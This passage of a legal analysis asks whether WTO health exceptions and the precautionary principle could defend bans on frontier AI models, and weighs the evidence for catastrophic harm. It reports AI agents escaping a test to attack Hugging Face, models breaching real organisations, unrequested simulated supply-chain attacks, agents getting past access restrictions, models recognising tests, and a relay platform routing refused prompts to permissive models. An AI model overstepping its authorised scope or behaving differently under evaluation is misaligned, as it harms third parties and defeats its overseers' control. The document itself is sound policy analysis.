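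The argument for applying reasoning about goods to services rests on *US–Gambling*. The WTO Appellate Body treated decisions on GATT Article XX as relevant to GATS Article XIV because the two articles set out exceptions in the same manner and in similar language, notably the word "necessary" and the conditions in their opening clauses. That is a modest claim, and according to the WTO summary of the findings, the case concerned the exceptions for public morals and for securing compliance with other laws. The argument is stronger for health because the health exceptions in both agreements use identical words.

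A footnote in GATS lets governments invoke the public order exception only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The health exception that follows has no such footnote, so a complainant would struggle to argue that it contains an unstated minimum of seriousness or likelihood.

No panel appears to have applied Article XIV(b). Later respondents in services cases relied on other paragraphs, as Argentina did when it defended measures against tax evasion. *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel 2022), a study for the American consumer group Public Citizen, counts 48 attempts to use the GATT and GATS general exceptions. Its summary of the aims that governments invoked mentions public morals and public order for services, but not health.

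One likely reason is that governments have made few commitments in the services where health is most obviously at stake. Gola (2020), in *Right to Health in GATS*, found that only 49 of 164 WTO members had made commitments on hospital services by January 2020, and 52 on medical and dental services. Governments seldom need an exception for services they have not committed to open, and Gola had to base her analysis of the exception on a hypothetical government that had opened its health sector completely. By contrast, many members have opened their computer services, so a dispute over Measure A or B could easily become the first to test Article XIV(b).

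By Rangel's count, only two of 48 attempted defences succeeded, and both concerned the conservation of natural resources. *EC–Asbestos* is not among the successes because the Appellate Body found no breach for the exception to excuse. Public Citizen campaigns to rewrite these rules, and its way of counting suits that purpose, but the figures also show where the defences fail. Of the 40 that panels considered, nine failed because the measure did not fit the aim named in the exception, 17 because the measure was not "necessary" or closely enough related to that aim, and 12 under the opening clause. Only one defence based on health or natural resources failed at the first of these stages.

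So if precaution mainly makes it easier to show that a danger exists, it helps at a stage where respondents seldom lose. That record may be a poor guide to an AI case, however, because governments that invoked the health exception were usually responding to dangers that were easy to show, such as cigarettes or waste tyres, which breed mosquitoes and catch fire.

### The precautionary principle outside the WTO

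A respondent might also look for support in general international law. The usual starting point is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It states the precautionary principle in its familiar form, but refers only to "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The declaration is not a treaty, but many environmental treaties contain similar language.

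The most useful phrase for a government worried about AI, "plausible indications of potential risks", comes from a 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The opinion concerned the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep ocean floor, an industry whose effects were largely unknown. The Chamber said that such a state must take precautions where the evidence is insufficient but there are such indications, and that ignoring them breaches its duty of due diligence (the duty to make a proper effort to prevent harm). It also saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law.

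The full tribunal went further in its 2024 opinion on climate change. It advised that states' duty to act against marine pollution from greenhouse gases does not depend on scientific certainty, and that precaution is all the more necessary because the damage may be serious and irreversible. But the tribunal was interpreting a treaty that already obliges states to prevent marine pollution. The science of greenhouse gases was also very strong by then, although it was still uncertain how much harm there would be and where. No one appearing before the tribunal was defending a measure against a harm whose existence scientists disputed.

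The International Court of Justice has been more guarded. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that paper-pulp mills in Uruguay were polluting the river between the two countries, and argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove the mills harmless. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty on the river, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. Argentina still had to prove pollution in breach of the treaty, and it failed to do so.

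In its advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the Court treated the "precautionary approach or principle" as a guide to interpreting states' obligations and connected it with due diligence. This gives precaution more authority than it had when the WTO last considered its status. But a government must still identify another obligation through which precaution applies.

### What the European courts refuse

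The European Union has the most developed case law on precaution, partly because its treaty names the principle. Its courts have repeatedly let governments restrict products on inconclusive evidence. In *Toolex Alpha* (2000), the Court of Justice accepted a Swedish ban, with exemptions, on industrial use of the solvent trichloroethylene, although researchers had not established the level at which exposure became dangerous.

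EU courts have also drawn a limit that resembles the Appellate Body's. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed to promote growth. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant and that related medicines would stop working in people. Although the EU's scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk, the court upheld the ban because the institutions had serious scientific reasons for departing from that advice. But the court said that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support.

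Norway refused to let Kellogg's sell cornflakes with added vitamins and iron, arguing that Norwegians did not need them and might consume too much. In 2001 the EFTA Court, which hears cases from European countries outside the EU that take part in its single market, ruled against Norway. It held that purely hypothetical considerations could not justify the restriction.

These judgments often both support precaution and limit it, so quotations from them need care. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), which concerned Italian restrictions on foods made from genetically modified maize, the Court of Justice said that a government may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but a few paragraphs earlier it had excluded purely hypothetical risks. In *Artegodan* (2002), the EU's lower court called precaution a general principle of EU law, then annulled the European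 Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because no new scientific evidence justified it.

European law would support an AI measure based on a recognised mechanism of harm, even if research is incomplete, but not one for which the government could only describe a scenario. The SPS cases reach roughly the same result, although the EU courts interpret different treaties and their rulings do not bind a WTO panel. Europe's precautionary principle would therefore be unlikely to justify a measure that fails the Appellate Body's own test for a risk.

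### How outside law could reach a panel

WTO panels hear claims only under WTO agreements, but they must interpret those agreements under customary rules of treaty interpretation. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which restates those rules, requires interpreters to consider "relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". If precaution is such a rule, a panel should consider it when interpreting "necessary to protect" life.

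The outcome then depends on who "the parties" are. In *EC–Biotech*, the European Communities wanted the panel to consider the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Biosafety Protocol, which contains precautionary language about genetically modified organisms. The United States had ratified neither. The panel held that "the parties" means all parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. No environmental treaty is likely to meet that condition, and a future AI treaty probably would not either.

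Customary law and general principles of law bind states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, and the panel accepted that both can count as relevant rules. The European Communities argued that precaution had become such a rule. The panel declined to take a position, as the Appellate Body had in 1998, because the legal debate was continuing and no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle. A respondent could use the opinions of 2011, 2024 and 2025 to reopen the argument, though none of them directly declares that precaution is customary law in every field.

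The panel in *EC–Biotech* still said that it could consult other treaties as evidence of the ordinary meaning of words, much as it would consult a dictionary. The Appellate Body had already gone further in *US–Shrimp* (1998), when it used modern environmental treaties to decide that living sea turtles were "exhaustible natural resources", though not every government in the dispute had ratified those treaties. In a 2011 dispute over aircraft subsidies, it spoke of balancing each member's own obligations against a consistent reading of international law, but did not settle who "the parties" are.

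Gola uses the same provision of the Vienna Convention to argue that panels should read GATS Article XIV(b) in the light of the human right to health. She argues that if a government has ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a measure it adopts to meet its duties under that covenant should weigh in its favour under the exception. The United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so on the *EC–Biotech* reading the covenant could not count as a relevant rule. It might still help to show that health is an aim of the highest importance, but after *EC–Asbestos* respondents need little help to show that.

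### Does precaution oblige states to regulate AI?

The most direct argument that precaution covers catastrophic AI harm is in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025). They argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and that precaution also helps states defend the restrictions they adopt.

Druzin and colleagues argue that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, and that people might not be able to stop it if it became more capable than they are. Scientists disagree about whether this threat is real. Druzin and colleagues distinguish this disagreement from cases where scientists accept a possible danger and dispute only its likelihood, and hold that precaution applies to both.

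They then argue that the principle now extends beyond environmental law, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement and the EU's use of precaution for health and consumer safety. They add that the principle was about people from the start, since the environmental declarations of 1972 and 1992 sought to protect human life and well-being. From this they conclude that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the alarm among leading AI researchers meets the threshold of serious or irreversible damage.

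The duty comes from the Seabed Disputes Chamber's link between precaution and due diligence, and from human rights law. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) followed a cyanide spill at a gold-processing plant. The European Court of Human Rights referred to the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life likewise requires governments to act against grave but uncertain threats, and so to regulate AI developers.

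The more modest half of their argument, that precaution permits restrictions, matters more in a WTO dispute because it can still shield a government from claims under trade law. They support it mostly with the passages on minority scientific opinion in *EC–Hormones* and *EC–Asbestos*, together with the European cases. They acknowledge that the principle does not release a state from its trade obligations. A respondent citing these WTO passages would be relying on the Appellate Body's own reading of the agreements, and would not need a general principle of international law.

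The case for a duty is weakest on the threshold. Druzin and colleagues say it is generally agreed that the risk of extinction is not zero. But no product has zero risk, which is why the Appellate Body does not count theoretical uncertainty as a risk. Their account of how an AI system might come to resist control is more useful because it describes a mechanism, but they support it largely with thought experiments and expert concern. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's phrase "plausible indications" seems to call for something that researchers have observed or measured.

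It is also unclear whether the principle applies outside environmental law. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar of environmental law, argued in *The precautionary principle in general international law* (2007) that in general law it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite him but prefer the broader view. The health treaties they cite do show that states often choose precaution outside the environment, but a rule that states keep writing into particular treaties doesn't necessarily bind them without one. The chemicals and organisms in those treaties also reach people largely through soil, water and food. In *EC–Hormones* the Appellate Body remarked that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law, and the international opinions since then have concerned the seabed and the climate. A principle extended to public health might cover an engineered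 pandemic, but a loss of control over software is further from anything that courts have considered.

A duty to regulate would not decide a trade dispute either. In *Mexico–Soft Drinks* (2006), Mexico defended a tax on drinks as a way to make the United States comply with a different treaty, and the Appellate Body refused to let the WTO become a forum for disputes under other agreements. A panel would probably not rule on whether international law obliged the respondent to control AI. Even if it accepted such a duty, a duty of due diligence lets governments choose how to meet it. In the *MOX Plant* case (2001), Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant. Citing "prudence and caution", the tribunal ordered the two countries to cooperate and exchange information, but it did not stop the plant. A complainant could argue that AI safety rules short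 of a ban would satisfy such a duty.

Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to bear the burden of proving that their products are safe before selling them, though they concede that this version of precaution lacks enough international support. *Pulp Mills* weighs against courts adopting such a rule. A government may still put this burden on developers in its own legislation, as governments do with new medicines, and then defend that legislation at the WTO. It would need to specify what proof it would accept. If it demanded proof that a model could never cause a catastrophe, no developer could comply, and the measure would in effect rest on theoretical uncertainty.

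James Flett, a lawyer in the European Commission's legal service, raises a different kind of objection in *If in Doubt, Leave It Out?* (2010). He treats precaution as only one half of a rational judgement about an uncertain danger, which considers both what might happen if we do nothing and what we stand to lose by acting. On his view, precaution means taking the danger seriously, and it gives no answer until we have also considered the losses from acting.

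The losses here could be large, and some concern health. Critics of AI regulation whom Druzin and colleagues discuss, including the law professor John McGinnis, argue that rules against a speculative threat would sacrifice nearly certain benefits. Human rights bodies also see AI as a means of protecting life, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has encouraged states to use it this way. A complainant could therefore rely on the right to life too, arguing that a ban on the most capable models would delay treatments for people who are ill now.

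Druzin and colleagues answer that Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way of reaching an aim, and does not require the aim to be worth its cost. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, allows for it where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign a probability. Their distinction between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit is sound, and it matches the WTO rule that a government chooses its own level of protection. But they thereby concede that a precautionary measure should be the least costly one that works, which is close to the test a panel applies when it looks for a reasonably available alternative.

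Flett's view seems the better guide to what would happen in a dispute. A panel applying the health exceptions already considers how grave the danger is, how good the evidence is and how much the measure restricts trade. If it then added a precautionary principle to the government's side, it would count the gravity of the danger twice. The principle's strongest use is the narrower one of persuading a panel to accept incomplete evidence when waiting for better evidence might prove fatal, though the government would still have to present the incomplete evidence.

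## What evidence of catastrophic AI harm could a government put before a panel?

Nobody has observed catastrophic harm from AI, so a respondent would have to build its case from evidence about parts of the danger. A complainant would ask for evidence of every step towards a catastrophe, as the panel did in *Japan–Apples*. Which steps lacked evidence would depend on how the harm was supposed to happen.

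Epidemics have killed millions of people, so it is beyond dispute that a biological weapon could cause mass death. It is less certain whether AI models make much difference to who can build one. For loss of human control, there is better evidence for some of the early steps than for the last. In 2026 AI systems broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, but nobody has shown how events like these would end in mass death.

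Evidence helps the respondent most if it concerns the models that the measure bans, comes from a qualified and respected source, and points to an ascertainable danger rather than theoretical uncertainty. Very little of the evidence from 2026 meets all three conditions.

### Can a model help a novice make a virus?

The best experiment on biological misuse seems at first to favour the complainant. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to carry out tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random to use the internet and the leading models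 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further in 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

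The trial was too small to support the claim a complainant would make, that scientists had looked for the danger and not found it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and far fewer did. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. They also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill in using them are improving.

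But an inconclusive trial doesn't help the respondent much, since it has the burden of proof. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, so the complainant could argue that any danger comes partly from public knowledge, which neither Measure A nor Measure B would affect.

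A panel would have good reason to trust the trial's source. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial's weakness is that it tested older models, from mid-2025. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

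### Anthropic's findings on weapons

For newer models, the evidence comes mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that a model at the lower level, CB-1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

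Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives the same result. Anthropic explains that the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Three months earlier, in the June card for Claude Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

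The wording of these findings matters in law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A complainant would call that theoretical uncertainty. Anthropic went further in its 2026 judgement on Mythos 5.1 by stating what the model could do, so a respondent would be wise to rely mainly on that judgement rather than on the 2025 precautions.

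The complainant would reply that Anthropic tested a model that ordinary customers can't buy. The company gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and it put biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version on general release. If the ban covers the version on general release, the respondent needs evidence that its safeguards fail.

A government could put a little evidence before a panel. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. One was a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that it came through an intermediary platform that bypassed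 regional restrictions and sent refused prompts to other companies' more permissive models. After Anthropic closed the accounts, the operator returned under new identities.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked access to its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. This makes Measure A harder to defend, because it suggests that models below a high threshold may be useful for the same work.

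These cases involve real users, unlike the laboratory tests, but they don't show that anyone intended to kill. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company said the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not demonstrate that anybody would use that capability for a weapon. The company also said it could not assert that the scientists meant harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine. A respondent with these five cases would be in a slightly better position than the European Communities were when they argued that farmers misused hormones.

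### Attacks on infrastructure

People could also use AI to attack the computers that run hospitals, power stations or water supplies. In early August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its GPT-6 Astra model was at the Critical level of cyber risk, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Under the framework that OpenAI published in 2025, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level. It had moved from doubt to a finding, as Anthropic had done on biological weapons.

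Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with governments already use general-purpose AI in their attacks, and that in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer by itself) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They add that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

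A respondent could therefore satisfy a panel fairly easily that serious cyberattacks are a danger. Showing that they could cause mass death is harder. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers across England's health service and forced hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in deaths. A respondent could say that the WannaCry attackers wanted ransom money, and that an attacker who wanted to kill would choose differently. That may well be true, but it is a hypothetical argument with no past case to support it.

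Because the health exceptions protect life in general, the respondent government could say that its aim was to prevent the deaths of some hospital patients, not a catastrophe. Its evidence would then match its aim better, but the smaller danger would make it harder to justify removing a whole class of models from the market.

### Agents outside their limits

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The closest thing to it so far happened during an OpenAI test of hacking skill. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

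METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

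In similar but smaller incidents, Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

For years, the argument that AI systems might pursue a goal by means nobody had approved rested largely on thought experiments. Investigators have now examined and described a case in which hundreds of agents did so together, against a real company, without their developer knowing. A respondent can cite this case as stronger evidence for part of the danger.

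The complainant has good answers, though. OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task, so it was unsurprising that they attacked computers, even if they attacked the wrong ones. OpenAI contained them once it understood what had happened, and nobody is known to have been hurt. For the incident to be a small version of a catastrophe, later agents would have to avoid containment after people had noticed them, obtain the means to kill on a large scale, and use those means. The July attack provides no evidence on any of these steps.

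*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models before release. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (one that tampers with software other people install) in 29.2% of simulated runs, although nobody had asked for it and the targets were out of bounds. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

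This may be the most useful evidence on control for a lawyer, although the Hugging Face attack is more dramatic. An independent public body tested a named product, and another laboratory with the same access could in principle repeat the test. The institute also found a large difference between two models, so a government could use the result to explain why it had banned one and left the other on sale. However, the test took place in a simulation, with the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version turned off.

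### Developers who stopped

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped more work after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

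These pauses are evidence of what the developers believed, and the belief was probably sincere because pausing is expensive. A respondent could ask why a government should be less cautious than the manufacturer. But the companies paused in response to particular faults and meant to resume once they had fixed them, as careful manufacturers of aircraft or medicines also do. A complainant would point out that Anthropic's chief executive called publicly on 12 September for the industry to pace its progress, and that the company released Opus 5.5 ten days later. METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

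### The nearest thing to an international finding

No international body that assesses AI has the standing of those that assessed hormones and asbestos. The nearest equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel.

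The report's own terms limit its authority. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Under a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or of the governments behind it. The listed nominating members include China and the European Union but not the United States, the most likely complainant against a ban on large models.

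On loss of control, the finding favours the complainant. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though they are improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. A respondent would answer that the report covers research published before December 2025, so it does not account for the Hugging Face attack or any model released in 2026. That reply is partly fair, but Measure A would withdraw models already on sale, including some from 2025. It would be strange to defend this with a report whose experts thought models of that period could not cause the harm.

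Bengio and colleagues say that some risks, such as those from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, now have robust empirical support, while the evidence for others rests on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, notes that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI "vary widely".

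A respondent could use that passage to argue that the science is unsettled in the sense of the SPS Agreement's rule on provisional measures, because an international group of experts has identified the gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda published in July, would support the point because it lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that still need research. If scientists are still working out how to assess a risk, an ordinary risk assessment may not yet be possible. Under the health exceptions, though, this argument would at most persuade a panel to view the respondent's evidence more favourably.

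### Scientists on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could escape human control and kill on a vast scale. LeCun has dismissed this fear for years, and still holds that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). A panel could easily find a qualified and respected source for either opinion.

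In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Hinton, Bengio and 23 others argued that developers may build systems that pursue undesirable goals, that nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably with human intentions, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. The paper's co-authors include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. If the United States or China challenged a ban, the respondent could therefore cite eminent scientists from the complainant's own country.

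Most of these people think a catastrophe is possible but don't claim to know that it will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do expect one, and argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their conclusion best fits the respondent's case for a ban, but their argument is mainly theoretical and concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist.

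Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would probably be the complainant's best witnesses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a capable AI system does not automatically become powerful, because people decide what it may access, and that ordinary methods such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs can control it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing the wrong goals, the most speculative danger they discuss, because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. But they think research can reduce this uncertainty, so even on their account the danger might count as unknown rather than imaginary.

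Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group. They accept much of the same evidence about what models can do, but disagree about whether the step from today's incidents to a disaster is likely. A panel can learn only a little about that from experiments on present models. The respondent can rely on scientists in the minority, but they need some research on the point at issue, which Dr Lucier's estimate lacked in *EC–Hormones*.

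### Would a developer's own report help the respondent?

Since a government may rely on another country's risk assessment, it could probably rely on a company's too. A panel would probably find it credible when a manufacturer says that its product could help somebody make a known biological weapon, because the manufacturer has little apparent reason to say so if it isn't true. But the statement binds no party to the dispute, because the complainant is a government, not the company.

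The developers' own conclusions are reassuring, which makes the government's case harder. In a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by the model itself as "very low but not negligible". In July 2026 it rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, meaning the danger from a model's own misbehaviour, as "very low". In September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low". A respondent would welcome the phrase "not negligible", because Japan lost the apples dispute after the panel had called the risk negligible. The complainant would ask how a risk that the manufacturer calls low, after months of testing, could justify a total ban.

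Under the standard from the second hormones dispute, a government could accept a developer's data and reject its conclusion, and Anthropic itself supplies some reasons for doing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues its case claim by claim and then lists ways it might be wrong. Anthropic's models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. They may also recognise tests more often than it believes, and behave differently when they do. Bengio and colleagues confirm that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a respondent can say that the reassuring results come from tests with a known fault. It should not go on to argue that no test could ever be trusted, because that argument would again rest on theoretical uncertainty.

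Lack of independence is another weakness. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and the August report records changes since the previous report to those for novel weapons and automated AI research. The August report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the product being assessed. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders who examined the published evidence for the CB-2 decision, points out how much the decision depends on evaluations that people must run by hand. Outsiders can't easily repeat such work. Some critics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one.

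Developers own the test results for their models, so the respondent may also lack the evidence it needs most, as the European Communities did on the hormone MGA. A government planning a ban could avoid this by first passing a law requiring developers to disclose their results to its regulator, which would give it evidence to submit.

A developer's report is good evidence of what a model can do, especially where the company admits something embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and on that question it would usually help the complainant.

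### Choosing the panel's experts

WTO dispute rules allow a panel to consult scientists, and a panel facing this evidence would almost certainly do so. Canada objected to none of the experts in *EC–Asbestos*, but the parties to an AI dispute would probably object to some. Experts must disclose any interest that could cast doubt on their independence, and the leading researchers on AI risk tend to work for developers, hold shares in them, advise governments or campaign for a particular law.

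The field is also small. Luca Righetti of METR was a senior author of the laboratory trial with novices and a reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and tested Opus 5.5 for Anthropic before the model's release. None of this is improper, but a respondent that took a more pessimistic view of AI risk than the *International AI Safety Report* could object to well over 100 people as panel experts because they had worked on the report, as Europe did to two JECFA experts in *US–Continued Suspension*.

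Signatures cause a similar problem. In 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A complainant would say that a signatory had prejudged the case, and a respondent would say the same about LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor.

One solution is to choose experts with narrower knowledge. A virologist can say which steps in making a pathogen most beginners fail at, and whether a model's instructions would help with them. An engineer who has dealt with attacks on hospitals can say how quickly staff recover their systems. Neither needs an opinion on superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the same problem in designing an expert council for a treaty. He argues that governments might well disagree with the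 council's estimate of the overall likelihood of catastrophe, because they could weigh the various risks differently or be more or less cautious. He suggests that the council might instead judge specific questions the governments had agreed on beforehand.

This suits WTO law quite well, because a panel isn't supposed to ask its experts whether they would have banned the product. But narrow experts can testify only about single steps, while the whole case for a ban over loss of control depends on how the steps connect. Someone would have to testify about those connections, and one of the parties would challenge whoever did.

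### How well the evidence fits Measures A and B

| Evidence | Does it concern the banned models? | Qualified and respected source? | Ascertainable danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by Hong and colleagues | Models from mid-2025 only | Yes | A modest effect that may be nil |
| Anthropic's CB-1 judgement | Named models, without their safeguards | Yes, but the manufacturer | Yes, for help with known weapons |
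| Anthropic's five biological cases | Its own models, including weaker ones | Yes, but the manufacturer | Capability, without proof of intent |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | One named model | Yes, but the manufacturer | Yes for cyberattacks, not for mass death |
| UK institute's simulated attacks | Two named models, without their safeguards | Yes, and independent | Yes, for forbidden attacks in a simulation |
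| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's agents | Yes, with METR's separate inquiry | Yes for unauthorised attacks, not for mass death |
| Bengio and colleagues on loss of control | AI in general | Yes | For future systems only |
| Warnings by Hinton, Russell and others | AI in general | Yes | A mechanism, mostly from theory |

Measure B has stronger evidence behind it. It bans models that can give material help with mass-casualty weapons, and Anthropic's description of CB-1 comes close to that definition. A government could adopt the company's judgement, have its own scientists check it, and present a danger tied to particular products. It would then have to ban Opus 5.5, one of the most widely useful models on the market, and explain why the safeguards on the public version were not enough. Its best evidence that they were not enough is the relay platform in the chikungunya case.

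The other half of Measure B, on models able to evade human control, is harder to defend. The July attack and the British tests show models breaking rules, sometimes unnoticed for days, but evading control suggests something more lasting. The government could define the term to cover what investigators have seen, such as attacks on forbidden targets. Its evidence would then fit the definition, but the harm it showed would be damage to computers.

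The evidence for Measure A is weaker, because almost nothing in the table concerns training compute. The British result is suggestive, since the newer model misbehaved more than four times as often as the older one, but the figures do not link the difference to the size of the training run. Bengio and colleagues note that capability gains come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* comes closest to the evidence required, in a heading about capabilities and tendencies that might change suddenly with scale. That heading is in a list of things the company might have got wrong, so it describes a possibility that nobody has yet observed.

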